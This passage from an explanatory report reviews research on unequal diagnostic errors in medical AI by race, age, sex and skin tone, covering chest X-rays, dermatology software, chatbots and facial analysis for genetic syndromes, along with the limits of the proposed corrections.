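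Doctors' mistakes distort the test differently. If radiologists overlooked disease in some Black patients and recorded them as healthy, the test will count a classifier as right when it repeats the mistake and wrong when it detects the disease. Since the test images came from the same records as the training images, Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that the test might show no gap for an unfair model and a gap for a fair one. Errors of this kind would be more likely to hide underdiagnosis than to make it appear where there is none.

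Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine*, arguing that researchers must account for other differences between groups before they attribute a gap to race or sex. According to Lee (2022), in *Diagnosis*, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues agreed in their reply about the differences in how common disease is, the difficulty of training on biased data and the weakness of automatic labels. They maintained that the data contain biases that developers must deal with before hospitals use such software.

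Glocker and colleagues then tested how much the make-up of the groups mattered by resampling the test images so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and in how common disease was. The table shows what percentage of the X-rays with disease the network missed, before and after this balancing.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, any disease | 19 → 20 | 17 → 19 | 25 → 21 |
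| Stanford, any disease | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 23 → 20 |
| Boston, pleural effusion | 16 → 15 | 16 → 18 | 21 → 20 |
| Stanford, pleural effusion | 23 → 22 | 22 → 20 | 29 → 28 |

Balancing removed most of the gap for the "no finding" label, so Bernhardt and colleagues were largely right about that label. But balancing hardly changed the gap for pleural effusion, which the network still missed more often in Black patients at both hospitals. Age and disease frequency can't explain that gap, though label errors might.

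The gaps also stayed much the same when the researchers trained the network at one hospital and tested it at the other. They take this as a sign that the gaps come more from the test patients than from what the network learned. Even so, a hospital's real patients are not balanced. If the network misses 25% of sick Black patients because they are younger on average, knowing the cause does not lower that rate.

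### Reading race from a scan

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can be trained to predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally assumed nobody could do. The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Most of these results held up on scans from hospitals that had supplied no training images.

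Most of the possible explanations failed when tested. Body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and breast density 0.54. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only about 0.65. Removing bone density information from the X-rays or restricting the training to one machine or one hospital made little difference. A ninth of the image was usually enough for the networks. They did better than chance on images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, and still did well on images filtered until no anatomy was recognisable.

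Radiologists can't check a neural network's ability to identify race from chest X-rays by looking at the images themselves. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three experienced radiologists to judge race from 480 chest X-rays, and the radiologists did hardly better than guessing. On the same images, a network identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

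Race may be harder to predict from other kinds of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, but were less accurate for race and did not carry over well between institutions. The race predictions seemed to rely on other traits that differ between racial groups in the data.

### Whether the software uses race

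If a network can detect race, it might use race as a shortcut in diagnosis. For example, if doctors at the hospital that supplied the training data had recorded less disease in Black patients, rightly or wrongly, the network could raise the "no finding" score of any X-ray with features typical of Black patients' X-rays.

Gichoya and colleagues regard this as an enormous risk. Glocker and colleagues reply that finding information about race in a model does not prove that the model uses it. The usual test replaces the final layer of a disease classifier, keeps the rest of the model fixed, and trains the new layer to predict race from the same 1,024 numbers that the original layer received. If the new layer succeeds, the numbers contain information about race, but the original layer may have ignored it. For instance, body mass index is calculated from height and weight, which also allow a fair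 guess at a person's sex, but the formula does not use that guess.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers the best evidence that models use age, race and sex as shortcuts. The team trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays with different methods and settings. The more easily they could read one of these traits from a model, the more unequal its errors tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age with the "no finding" label, 0.71 for race with pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex with pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so might a third factor, such as a training setting that affects both measures.

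*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a similar check for developers, which measures whether a model's error gaps grow as it encodes a trait more strongly. A more recent experiment makes race shortcuts seem less important. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers built on many different networks, including an untrained one with random settings. The median gap in false alarms between racial groups was 9.3 percentage points with the untrained network and 9.2 with the public, trained ones, so the gap does not depend on what a network learned beforehand. Race could still play a part, because even an untrained network's output can contain some information about race, and the researchers trained the final layer on the hospitals' labels.

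### A worse reading or a badly placed threshold

The software can make more errors in one group because it is worse at telling that group's sick patients from its healthy ones, or because it gives that group higher or lower scores than other groups. Only a better model can fix the first problem, but moving the threshold can fix the second. Groups A and B in the example could have the second problem, since one has more misses and the other has more false alarms.

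Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models for 13 findings to see which problem is more common. They used the AUC to measure how well each model separated X-rays with a finding from those without it. In this study, a false positive is a false alarm for a disease, not a wrong "no finding".

| Significant difference between racial groups | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Separating sick from healthy (AUC) | 0 of 117 models | 0 of 117 models |
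| Missed disease | 0 of 117 models | 0 of 117 models |
| False alarms | 107 of 117 models | 54 of 117 models |
| Median gap in false alarms, per 100 X-rays without the disease | 12 | 6 |

These results suggest that the differences between groups come from the threshold at which a model reports disease. In the Boston data, the racial group with the fewest false alarms also had the most missed disease in 60 of the 117 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among Boston patients under 40, the models' median false alarm rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients, while the median share of findings missed was 50% for Hispanic patients and 30% for white patients.

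But the test could easily fail to detect a real gap, especially in the rate of missed disease, because far fewer X-rays show a given disease than lack it. The test included only 552 Hispanic patients. For the AUC, a typical Boston test could reliably detect only gaps larger than about 8 percentage points, and the median gap was 6 points.

The threshold explains the gaps between age groups less well. Within hospitals, the AUC differed significantly by age in 64 of the 117 models. Age may also explain part of the insurance gap. Within hospitals, the false alarm rate differed by insurance in 116 models, but in only 18 when the researchers compared patients of similar age. Some of that drop may be due to the smaller groups.

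The study also found two ways that a statistical test can exaggerate racial gaps. The first is to pool data from different hospitals. When the researchers did this, the AUC differed by race in 40 models, although it differed in none within either hospital. The hospitals had different racial mixes, so a difference between hospitals looked like a difference between races. The second is to count several X-rays of one patient as separate people. When the researchers shuffled the race labels at random, a test that counted images still found a gap in false alarms 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that counted patients. The margins of error in the 2021 study are too narrow for a related reason. They come from training the network five times and testing it on the same images, so they leave out the chance variation in which patients were tested.

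### Comparing newer models with radiologists

Newer systems can learn from X-rays and their written reports, without diagnostic labels. One of these vision-language models, CheXzero, compares an X-ray with two sentences, such as "the patient has pneumonia" and "the patient has no pneumonia", and chooses the one that matches better. Because it does not train on diagnostic labels, it might have avoided their biases.

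A 2025 study by Yang and colleagues compared the CheXzero model with three radiologists on 666 Stanford X-rays. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three conditions. But its rate of missed disease varied more by sex, by age and by race than the radiologists' rates did on average. The model's gap between white men and Black women was especially large.

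This comparison matters because software with unequal errors could still be an improvement if doctors' errors were more unequal. But the comparison rests on few patients. If the 666 X-rays had the same racial mix as the whole collection, only about 36 showed Black patients, and fewer showed Black patients with a given condition. The paper's p-values, some below 10⁻²⁰⁰, are far smaller than so few patients could justify, probably because the test treated 1,000 random resamples of the same images as separate observations.

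The model's age gaps are better supported. On 39,053 X-rays from a Spanish hospital, the researchers compared how often the model missed findings in people over 80 and in people aged 18 to 40. The two rates differed by more than 20 percentage points for 45 of 48 findings. The rates for women and men differed by more than 5 points for 31 of the 48. The largest gaps come from rare findings. For tracheostomy tubes, the age gap was 100 points, which suggests that one of the age groups had very few of them.

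Training without labels did not consistently narrow or widen the gaps. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional classifier on the Boston X-rays, but generally larger ones on X-rays from other hospitals. Adding the patient's sex, race or age to the sentences given to CheXzero narrowed the gaps for some conditions but not for pneumonia. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports that another large general-purpose model separated patients by sex and race more clearly in its internal numbers than a conventional classifier did.

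### Other scans, and evidence of harm

*Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model on primary open-angle* (2023) reports that, in a single collection of eye scans, a model for diagnosing glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, made unequal errors that affected women and people under 60. Lotfinia and colleagues tested eight glaucoma models and found no significant difference by race, ethnicity or sex, but the median gap in false-alarm rates between age groups was 42 percentage points. Their test included only 422 Black and 244 Asian patients, so it could have missed sizeable racial gaps.

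Software can also perform much worse outside the setting where its developer tested it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes software for detecting diabetic eye disease that found 87% of cases in validation. In public health clinics in northern India, it found 60% to 80%, and in the worst results it correctly cleared 14% of healthy eyes. This was partly because the clinics' cameras took poorer images. The difference is between places rather than between groups in one place, but it would most harm people who depend on clinics with basic equipment.

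None of these studies shows that a patient came to harm. They count errors on scans, almost all of them stored images with known labels, and do not follow patients to find out whether a missed disease delayed treatment. The X-ray tests also leave out the doctor who would normally see the scan too, and who might catch the software's mistake or might trust the software and look less carefully. Harm is a reasonable fear, particularly where software is used to decide who waits, but the evidence for it is indirect. For police face recognition, by contrast, court records document wrongful arrests of named people.

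### Corrections that work at one hospital

The obvious remedy is to train on more balanced data. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, found that unrepresentative data made up 38% of the sources of bias reported by studies, more than any other kind. Because this figure is based on how often researchers mention the problem, it doesn't measure how much of the gap the problem causes.

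Lotfinia and colleagues trained networks on equal numbers of X-rays from five racial categories. The median gap in false alarm rates was 9.6 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for networks trained on the natural mix. Balancing the data did not narrow this gap, but this was only a partial test because they still trained the final layer, which makes the diagnosis, on unbalanced data.

Yang and colleagues (2024) tested stronger corrections. Some gave more weight to under-represented groups in training. Others used adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from numbers the classifier produces, and the classifier is trained to make those predictions fail. These methods worked well at the hospital that supplied the training data. An ordinary model's rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to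 40 and those over 80. The best corrected models nearly closed that gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

The improvement often disappeared elsewhere. The researchers tested the Boston models on X-rays from five other collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam, for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a trait. In five of those combinations, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was positive but weak. So for half the combinations, a model's fairness in Boston was a weak or misleading predictor of its fairness elsewhere.

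A gap between women and men can appear when a model is used on X-rays from a different place. A model trained at Stanford had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for both sexes there. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left the women's rate 3.2 points higher than the men's.

The models from which it was hardest to predict patients' traits had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than the models that had looked fairest in Boston. A developer who can't test at other hospitals should therefore not choose a model by the size of its gap alone. Adversarial training did best of the methods tested, but it isn't suitable for every disease, because some traits are medically relevant. Sex, for example, affects the risk of breast cancer.

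### Changing the threshold, and making everyone equally badly off

A hospital can change a threshold without retraining the model. In the example, it could require a higher "no finding" score for group B. If the two groups' scores differ only by a shift, this would make group B's error rates equal to group A's. The classifier would miss 20 sick people in group B instead of 40, but would wrongly flag 160 healthy people instead of 80. Whether 20 more diagnoses are worth 80 more false alarms depends on the disease and what the follow-up tests involve.

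Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object to separate thresholds partly because some groups are small and racial categories are unclear. The police would face much the same problems, though hospitals have the advantage of usually knowing who the patient is.

A threshold can instead depend on how the X-ray was taken. Lotfinia and colleagues describe a study by Lotter that reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting separate thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back. Staff often take front-to-back X-rays at the bedside of patients too ill to stand, so the two views come from different kinds of patient. Setting thresholds by view needs no racial labels. A hospital could also use its own patients' X-rays to set the threshold, rather than accept the supplier's, which would address differences between hospitals. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking the threshold before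 retraining the model, but they did not test whether changing it removes the gaps without harming anybody.

Developers can also equalise error rates by making a classifier worse for the group it serves best. In the example, they could raise group A's underdiagnosis rate from 10% to 20%. The classifier would then miss 40 more sick people in group A and no fewer in group B, yet it would score as perfectly fair on a measure of the gap. Yang and colleagues warn that methods that enforce equality often cause this "leveling down". Developers can guard against it by reporting each group's error rates before and after a correction, as well as the gap.

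Even a correction that harms nobody can't equalise every measure at once. If both groups had underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis rates of 10%, a "no finding" result would be wrong 6.9% of the time in group A and 2.7% in group B, because disease is more common in group A. Yang and colleagues found a related conflict in practice when they studied the "no finding" label. The models with the most equal error rates tended to have scores that meant different things in different groups. A score of 0.8 might correspond to an 80% chance of being healthy in one group and a lower chance in another. A hospital has to decide which measure is most important to equalise for its use of the software, and for triage that is probably the underdiagnosis rate.

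### What regulators require

As of 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require developers of medical AI models to validate them on outside data and relied on the developers' own assessments, according to Yang and colleagues. This is a weak safeguard against unequal errors, because a model can appear fair on its developer's data and be unfair at another hospital. Yang and colleagues want regulators to consider monitoring how products perform in use, including whether they become less fair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already called for models to be checked for underdiagnosis in different patient groups before approval.

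Buyers often lack the information to judge the software. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a review covering about a decade, which found that the demographic make-up of the training data was disclosed for fewer than 30% of authorised devices, though disclosure practices were changing during that time. A hospital can test the software on its own past scans, but it needs enough sick patients in each group. With 50 sick patients in a group and a true underdiagnosis rate of 20%, the measured rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 31%.

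## Diagnosis from photographs of skin and faces

Skin colour changes how skin disease looks in a photograph. The bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease is typically red or pink on light skin, but can be brown, black, purple or off-white on dark skin. Eczema looks red on light skin and purple on dark skin, where it also tends to be drier and to leave lighter or darker patches. *CAMEO* (2026) notes that redness is harder to see on dark skin, so inflammatory diseases such as eczema go undiagnosed or seem milder than they are.

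Software therefore has to learn what each disease looks like on different skin, but public image collections contain too few images of darker skin. In the largest collections, often more than 70% of the images show fair skin, according to *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026). This is partly because clinics that serve mostly dark-skinned patients contribute fewer images, many of those patients have poorer access to care, and a lesion can blend into the pigment around it. Studies also often omit patients' ethnicity or skin type. *Systematic review of deep learning image analyses* (2023), which covered software for skin diseases other than cancer, found that only 12 of 64 studies reported either.

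### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

Until 2022, no public test collection included biopsy-confirmed skin cancers on dark skin. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, built one from 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford doctors had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. They matched lesions on dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) with lesions on light skin (types I and II) that had the same or a similar diagnosis, from patients of the same sex and similar age where possible. The collection includes 48 cancers on dark skin and 49 on light skin.

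They then tested three programs that classify a lesion as cancerous or harmless. The table includes each program's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Program | AUC in earlier tests | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Cancers found, light skin | Cancers found, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
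| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 | – | – |

The third program missed most cancers in every group, because the threshold that suited its original images classed most of these lesions as harmless.

All three programs did much worse than in their earlier tests, even on light skin, partly because the collection includes uncommon diseases and doctors had found even the harmless lesions suspicious enough to biopsy. With only about 50 cancers per group, each AUC could be off by nearly 0.1 in either direction. But the differences in the share of cancers found are much too large to be due to chance. DeepDerm found about 34 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 11 of the 48 on dark skin.

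In chest X-rays, much of the gap between racial groups seemed to come from the choice of threshold. Changing the threshold would not fix DeepDerm. Its AUC on dark skin was 0.50, so a lower threshold would catch more cancers but would also flag about as large a share of the harmless lesions as of the cancers.

More varied training data helped. Daneshjou and colleagues had access to the inner workings of DeepDerm and HAM 10000, so they trained both further on the new images. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and HAM 10000's to 0.74 and 0.77. Without the new images, training methods designed for fairness had not narrowed DeepDerm's gap between light and dark skin. However, all the photographs came from one university's clinics, and corrections to X-ray software often failed at other hospitals.

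Another problem is that many developers label their training photographs with dermatologists' opinions, without biopsies, so the software will learn to miss what the dermatologists missed. When three dermatologists judged the Stanford photographs, their majority verdict identified 72% of cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. That difference could be due to chance, but for common diseases alone the figures were 93% and 62%.

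In *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 studies. Eleven also found doctors or medical students less accurate on darker skin, while three found them more accurate. The reviewers rate the evidence as very uncertain. All 16 studies took place in North America or Europe, so we can't tell from them whether accuracy is lower because diseases are harder to see on dark skin or because doctors have had little practice with it.

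### Dark skin or unfamiliar diseases

A program trained on skin cancers in light-skinned patients may fail on a dark-skinned patient with eczema because of the skin colour, the disease, or both. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate these two causes. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category. A network trained on skin cancer images scored 0.62 on images of that kind, but 0.21 when sorting photographs of mostly non-cancerous conditions into seven categories, where guessing would score 0.14.

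The effect of skin tone looked smaller. On the Stanford collection, the best and worst skin-tone groups differed by 0.10 to 0.18 across four models. The worst group was not always the darkest, and for the cancer-trained network it was the lightest.

Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone. Their evidence that unfamiliar diseases matter a lot is good, but the comparison with skin tone is weaker. Each skin group had only 55 to 77 test images, and some gap between the best and worst of three groups will appear by chance even if the software treats them alike. The skin tone test also had only two possible answers, cancerous or harmless, so its gap can't be compared directly with a drop across many categories. Daneshjou and colleagues had matched the diagnoses in the light and dark groups, so an unfamiliar mix of diseases can't easily explain the cancers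 their programs missed on dark skin.

A clinic in a poor country may face both problems, since its patients often have darker skin and more infections than the patients in the training data. Kunwor and colleagues suggest starting from a general dermatology model rather than one trained on skin cancer. With ten labelled examples of each category, one general model reached 0.41, while the cancer-trained network stayed at 0.19.

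### Newer tests

Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined six studies that reported results by skin tone. The AUC was 0.89 for lighter skin (types I to III) and 0.82 for darker skin (types IV to VI). This means that, when comparing a cancer with a harmless lesion, the software ranked the harmless one as more likely to be cancer 11% of the time on lighter skin and 18% on darker skin.

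People now also show photographs of their skin to general-purpose chatbots. In *Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues (2026) gave the 656 Stanford photographs to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and March 2026 and asked for the three most likely diagnoses. A response scored 3 points if the correct diagnosis came first, 2 if second, 1 if third and 0 if missing. The table shows the average scores for cancers.

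| Chatbot | Types I–II (lightest) | Types III–IV | Types V–VI (darkest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |

Gemini was much better than ChatGPT at identifying cancers on light and medium skin but no better on dark skin, so Gemini had the wider gap between lighter and dark skin. On harmless lesions, ChatGPT did no worse on dark skin than on light. The scoring required the right type of cancer, so a response that named a different cancer could score 0 and still prompt the patient to see a doctor. Both chatbots raised the possibility of cancer very readily, and Gemini did so for 77% of the harmless lesions.

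Telling the chatbots the patient's skin type did not significantly improve their answers, and giving them a badly wrong skin type may do harm. When the researchers described light skin as dark or dark skin as light, ChatGPT dropped the correct cancer from its list for ten images and added it for two.

A second test of the same OpenAI model found no disadvantage for dark skin. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) used 460 lesions, 92 from each of five skin tone groups. When prompted to say whether a lesion was malignant, GPT-5.2 detected 79% of the cancers in the darkest group, 83% in the next darkest, and between 38% and 48% in the three lighter groups.

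The kind of image may explain the disagreement. Frederickson and colleagues used images from a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light, whereas the Stanford photographs are ordinary close-ups, mostly from smartphones. Frederickson and colleagues' darkest group also contained few people with very dark skin, because the whole collection had only six lesions in the darkest of its six categories and they merged these with the next. Bhagwat and colleagues' results are therefore the better guide to what happens when somebody with dark brown or black skin uploads a phone picture, though they are based on 48 cancers from one university.

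A model's average accuracy doesn't show whether it works equally well on all skin tones. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, found that Gemini 3 Flash named the diagnosis that two dermatologists favoured 29.1% of the time, compared with 28.6% for a third dermatologist. But the study had 78 cases, and only about 18 of the patients reported having dark skin, too few for a useful comparison between skin tones.

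Results on public image collections can also overstate how well a model performs in hospitals. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 included the correct diagnosis among its top three for between 32% and 49% of cases with public images, but for 25% of cases with photographs from hospital consultations. Adding the referring doctor's notes raised the hospital figure to 39%.

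### Doctors who use the software

In most clinics, a doctor would decide what to do with the software's suggestion. Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested this arrangement with 389 dermatologists and 459 general practitioners from 39 countries. The doctors looked at photographs of inflamed skin, typed up to three possible diagnoses, and then saw a suggestion from the software, which they could accept or ignore.

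Without help, the dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38% of the time and the general practitioners 19%. These figures are low partly because participants, unlike doctors in a clinic, couldn't ask questions or see the rest of the patient. Overall, participants were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin. General practitioners who saw mostly white patients had a gap of seven points.

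Both kinds of doctor were also less likely to recommend a biopsy for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema, when it appeared on dark skin. But dermatologists recommended biopsies for eczema more often on dark skin.

The software was right 47% of the time, and about equally often for every skin type. On the eight main diseases, it raised the accuracy of the dermatologists' first choice from 27% to 36% and the general practitioners' from 13% to 22%. Doctors replaced a correct first choice with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases.

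But the software improved general practitioners' accuracy less on dark skin than on light skin, widening the gap by about five percentage points. The dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly. Because the software was equally accurate on all skin types, the difference must have come from how the general practitioners used its suggestions. Groh and colleagues propose that a suggestion helps only if the doctor can judge it, and that general practitioners know less about what they can rule out on dark skin.

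So testing the software alone would have missed this effect. The effect does not justify withholding the software, because that would narrow the gap by making diagnoses less accurate for patients of every skin colour. Training the general practitioners might be a better way to narrow it. Those who felt they had enough training had a smaller gap before they saw the software's suggestion, though the evidence was borderline.

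### Genetic syndromes in a child's face

Around 30% to 40% of genetic disorders affect the shape of the face, according to *Deep Learning-Based Analysis of Face Images as a Screening Tool* (Geremek and Szklanny, 2021). Down syndrome is the best known example. Many others are so rare that a doctor may never have seen a case, and software can help by suggesting which ones to consider.

As in face recognition, the software first converts the face into an embedding. Geremek and Szklanny built their classifiers on networks designed for face recognition. The last step differs because the software has to find what unrelated children with one syndrome have in common and ignore what makes each child recognisable. It can do this by comparing the child's embedding with those of patients whose diagnosis is known, then ranking the syndromes by similarity. Face2Gene, a widely used product, gives doctors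 a ranked list like this. According to *Current genetic diagnostics in inborn errors of immunity*, it also gives paediatricians a single score for how likely a face is to show signs of any syndrome, to help them decide whether to refer the child for testing.

A child's ancestry affects the same features. *GestaltMatcher Database* gives the example of upward-slanting eyes, which are common in healthy Asian people but might be taken as a sign of a syndrome by a doctor elsewhere. The opposite mistake is to overlook a syndrome because the child doesn't resemble the European patients in the textbook or the training data.

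A team based mainly in Kinshasa and Leuven found this problem in both doctors and software (Lumaka, Cosemans and colleagues, *Facial dysmorphism is influenced by ethnic background of the patient*, 2017). Five African and five European clinicians judged the faces of 127 African children who had intellectual disability but not Down syndrome. The two groups agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

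The researchers then gave Face2Gene photographs of children with Down syndrome. It recognised the syndrome in 80% of the white children and 36.8% of the African children. After they trained it on photographs of African children with and without the syndrome, the rate for African children rose to 94.7%. Those two rates for African children match 7 and 18 out of 19, so the sample was probably small, but the improvement is too large to put down to chance. A lack of African children in the training data therefore explains the low initial rate much better than any difficulty in seeing Down syndrome in an African face.

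Later studies are more encouraging. Children's National Hospital's *Machine learning tool detects the risk of genetic syndromes in children* describes a 2021 study led by its researchers, including Antonio Porras, which used data from 2,800 children in 28 countries. The software was 88% accurate on average at detecting whether a child was likely to have a syndrome. The variety of the data should help with the problem that Lumaka and colleagues found, but accuracy could still differ by ancestry, since 88% is an average.

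In Colombia, where many people have mixed European, Native American and African ancestry, the software Face2Gene ranked Down syndrome first for every patient who had it, according to *Population-specific facial traits and diagnosis accuracy of genetic and rare diseases*. The patients' average similarity to the typical face of the syndrome was about the same as for European patients. But individual Colombian scores ranged from very high to very low, while no European score fell below medium. If the software is used with a threshold, or if a rarer syndrome has a similar score, it is most likely to miss the patients with very low scores.

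Specialists disagree about how much ancestry matters. *Diversity and dysmorphology*, a review, concludes that face analysis is accurate in populations around the world, and that some syndromes look different in different ethnic groups while others look much the same. *Objective differential diagnosis of Noonan and Williams–Beuren syndromes in diverse populations* reports that software could tell the two syndromes apart in patients worldwide with more than 85% accuracy, although their features varied with ethnic background. But a doctor trying to diagnose a child needs to pick one syndrome from hundreds, which is much harder than choosing between two. Good results for one syndrome are also weak evidence of accuracy for another, particularly if it is so rare that the software was trained on only a few patients, all from one continent.

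### What a missed syndrome costs

Genetic syndromes can come with severe heart, immune, hormonal and developmental problems, according to the CdLS Foundation's *Artificial intelligence detects risk of genetic syndromes in children*. With a diagnosis, doctors know which of these to look for. If the software misses the syndrome and nobody refers the child, a treatable heart defect may go unnoticed. The parents may also have another child without knowing whether the condition could recur.

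Face2Gene would miss 20 of every 100 white children with Down syndrome and 63 of every 100 African children with it, at the rates Lumaka and colleagues first measured. An experienced geneticist would catch many of the cases it missed. But Open Access Government reports that most children with genetic syndromes live in regions with scarce health care, where the software could be most useful and families are least likely to get a second opinion.

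### Matching patients to their records

Hospitals can also use face recognition to identify a patient and find their record. A false match opens somebody else's record, so a doctor might rely on the wrong blood group or list of allergies. A false non-match delays care while staff search by hand, which matters most if the patient is unconscious and can't give a name.

The groups that had more false matches in NIST's tests would probably have more in hospitals too. With some algorithms, these groups include old people, who make up a large share of hospital patients. Illness or an oxygen mask could change the rates, though. Staff can easily check a match by asking a conscious patient for their date of birth before opening the record.
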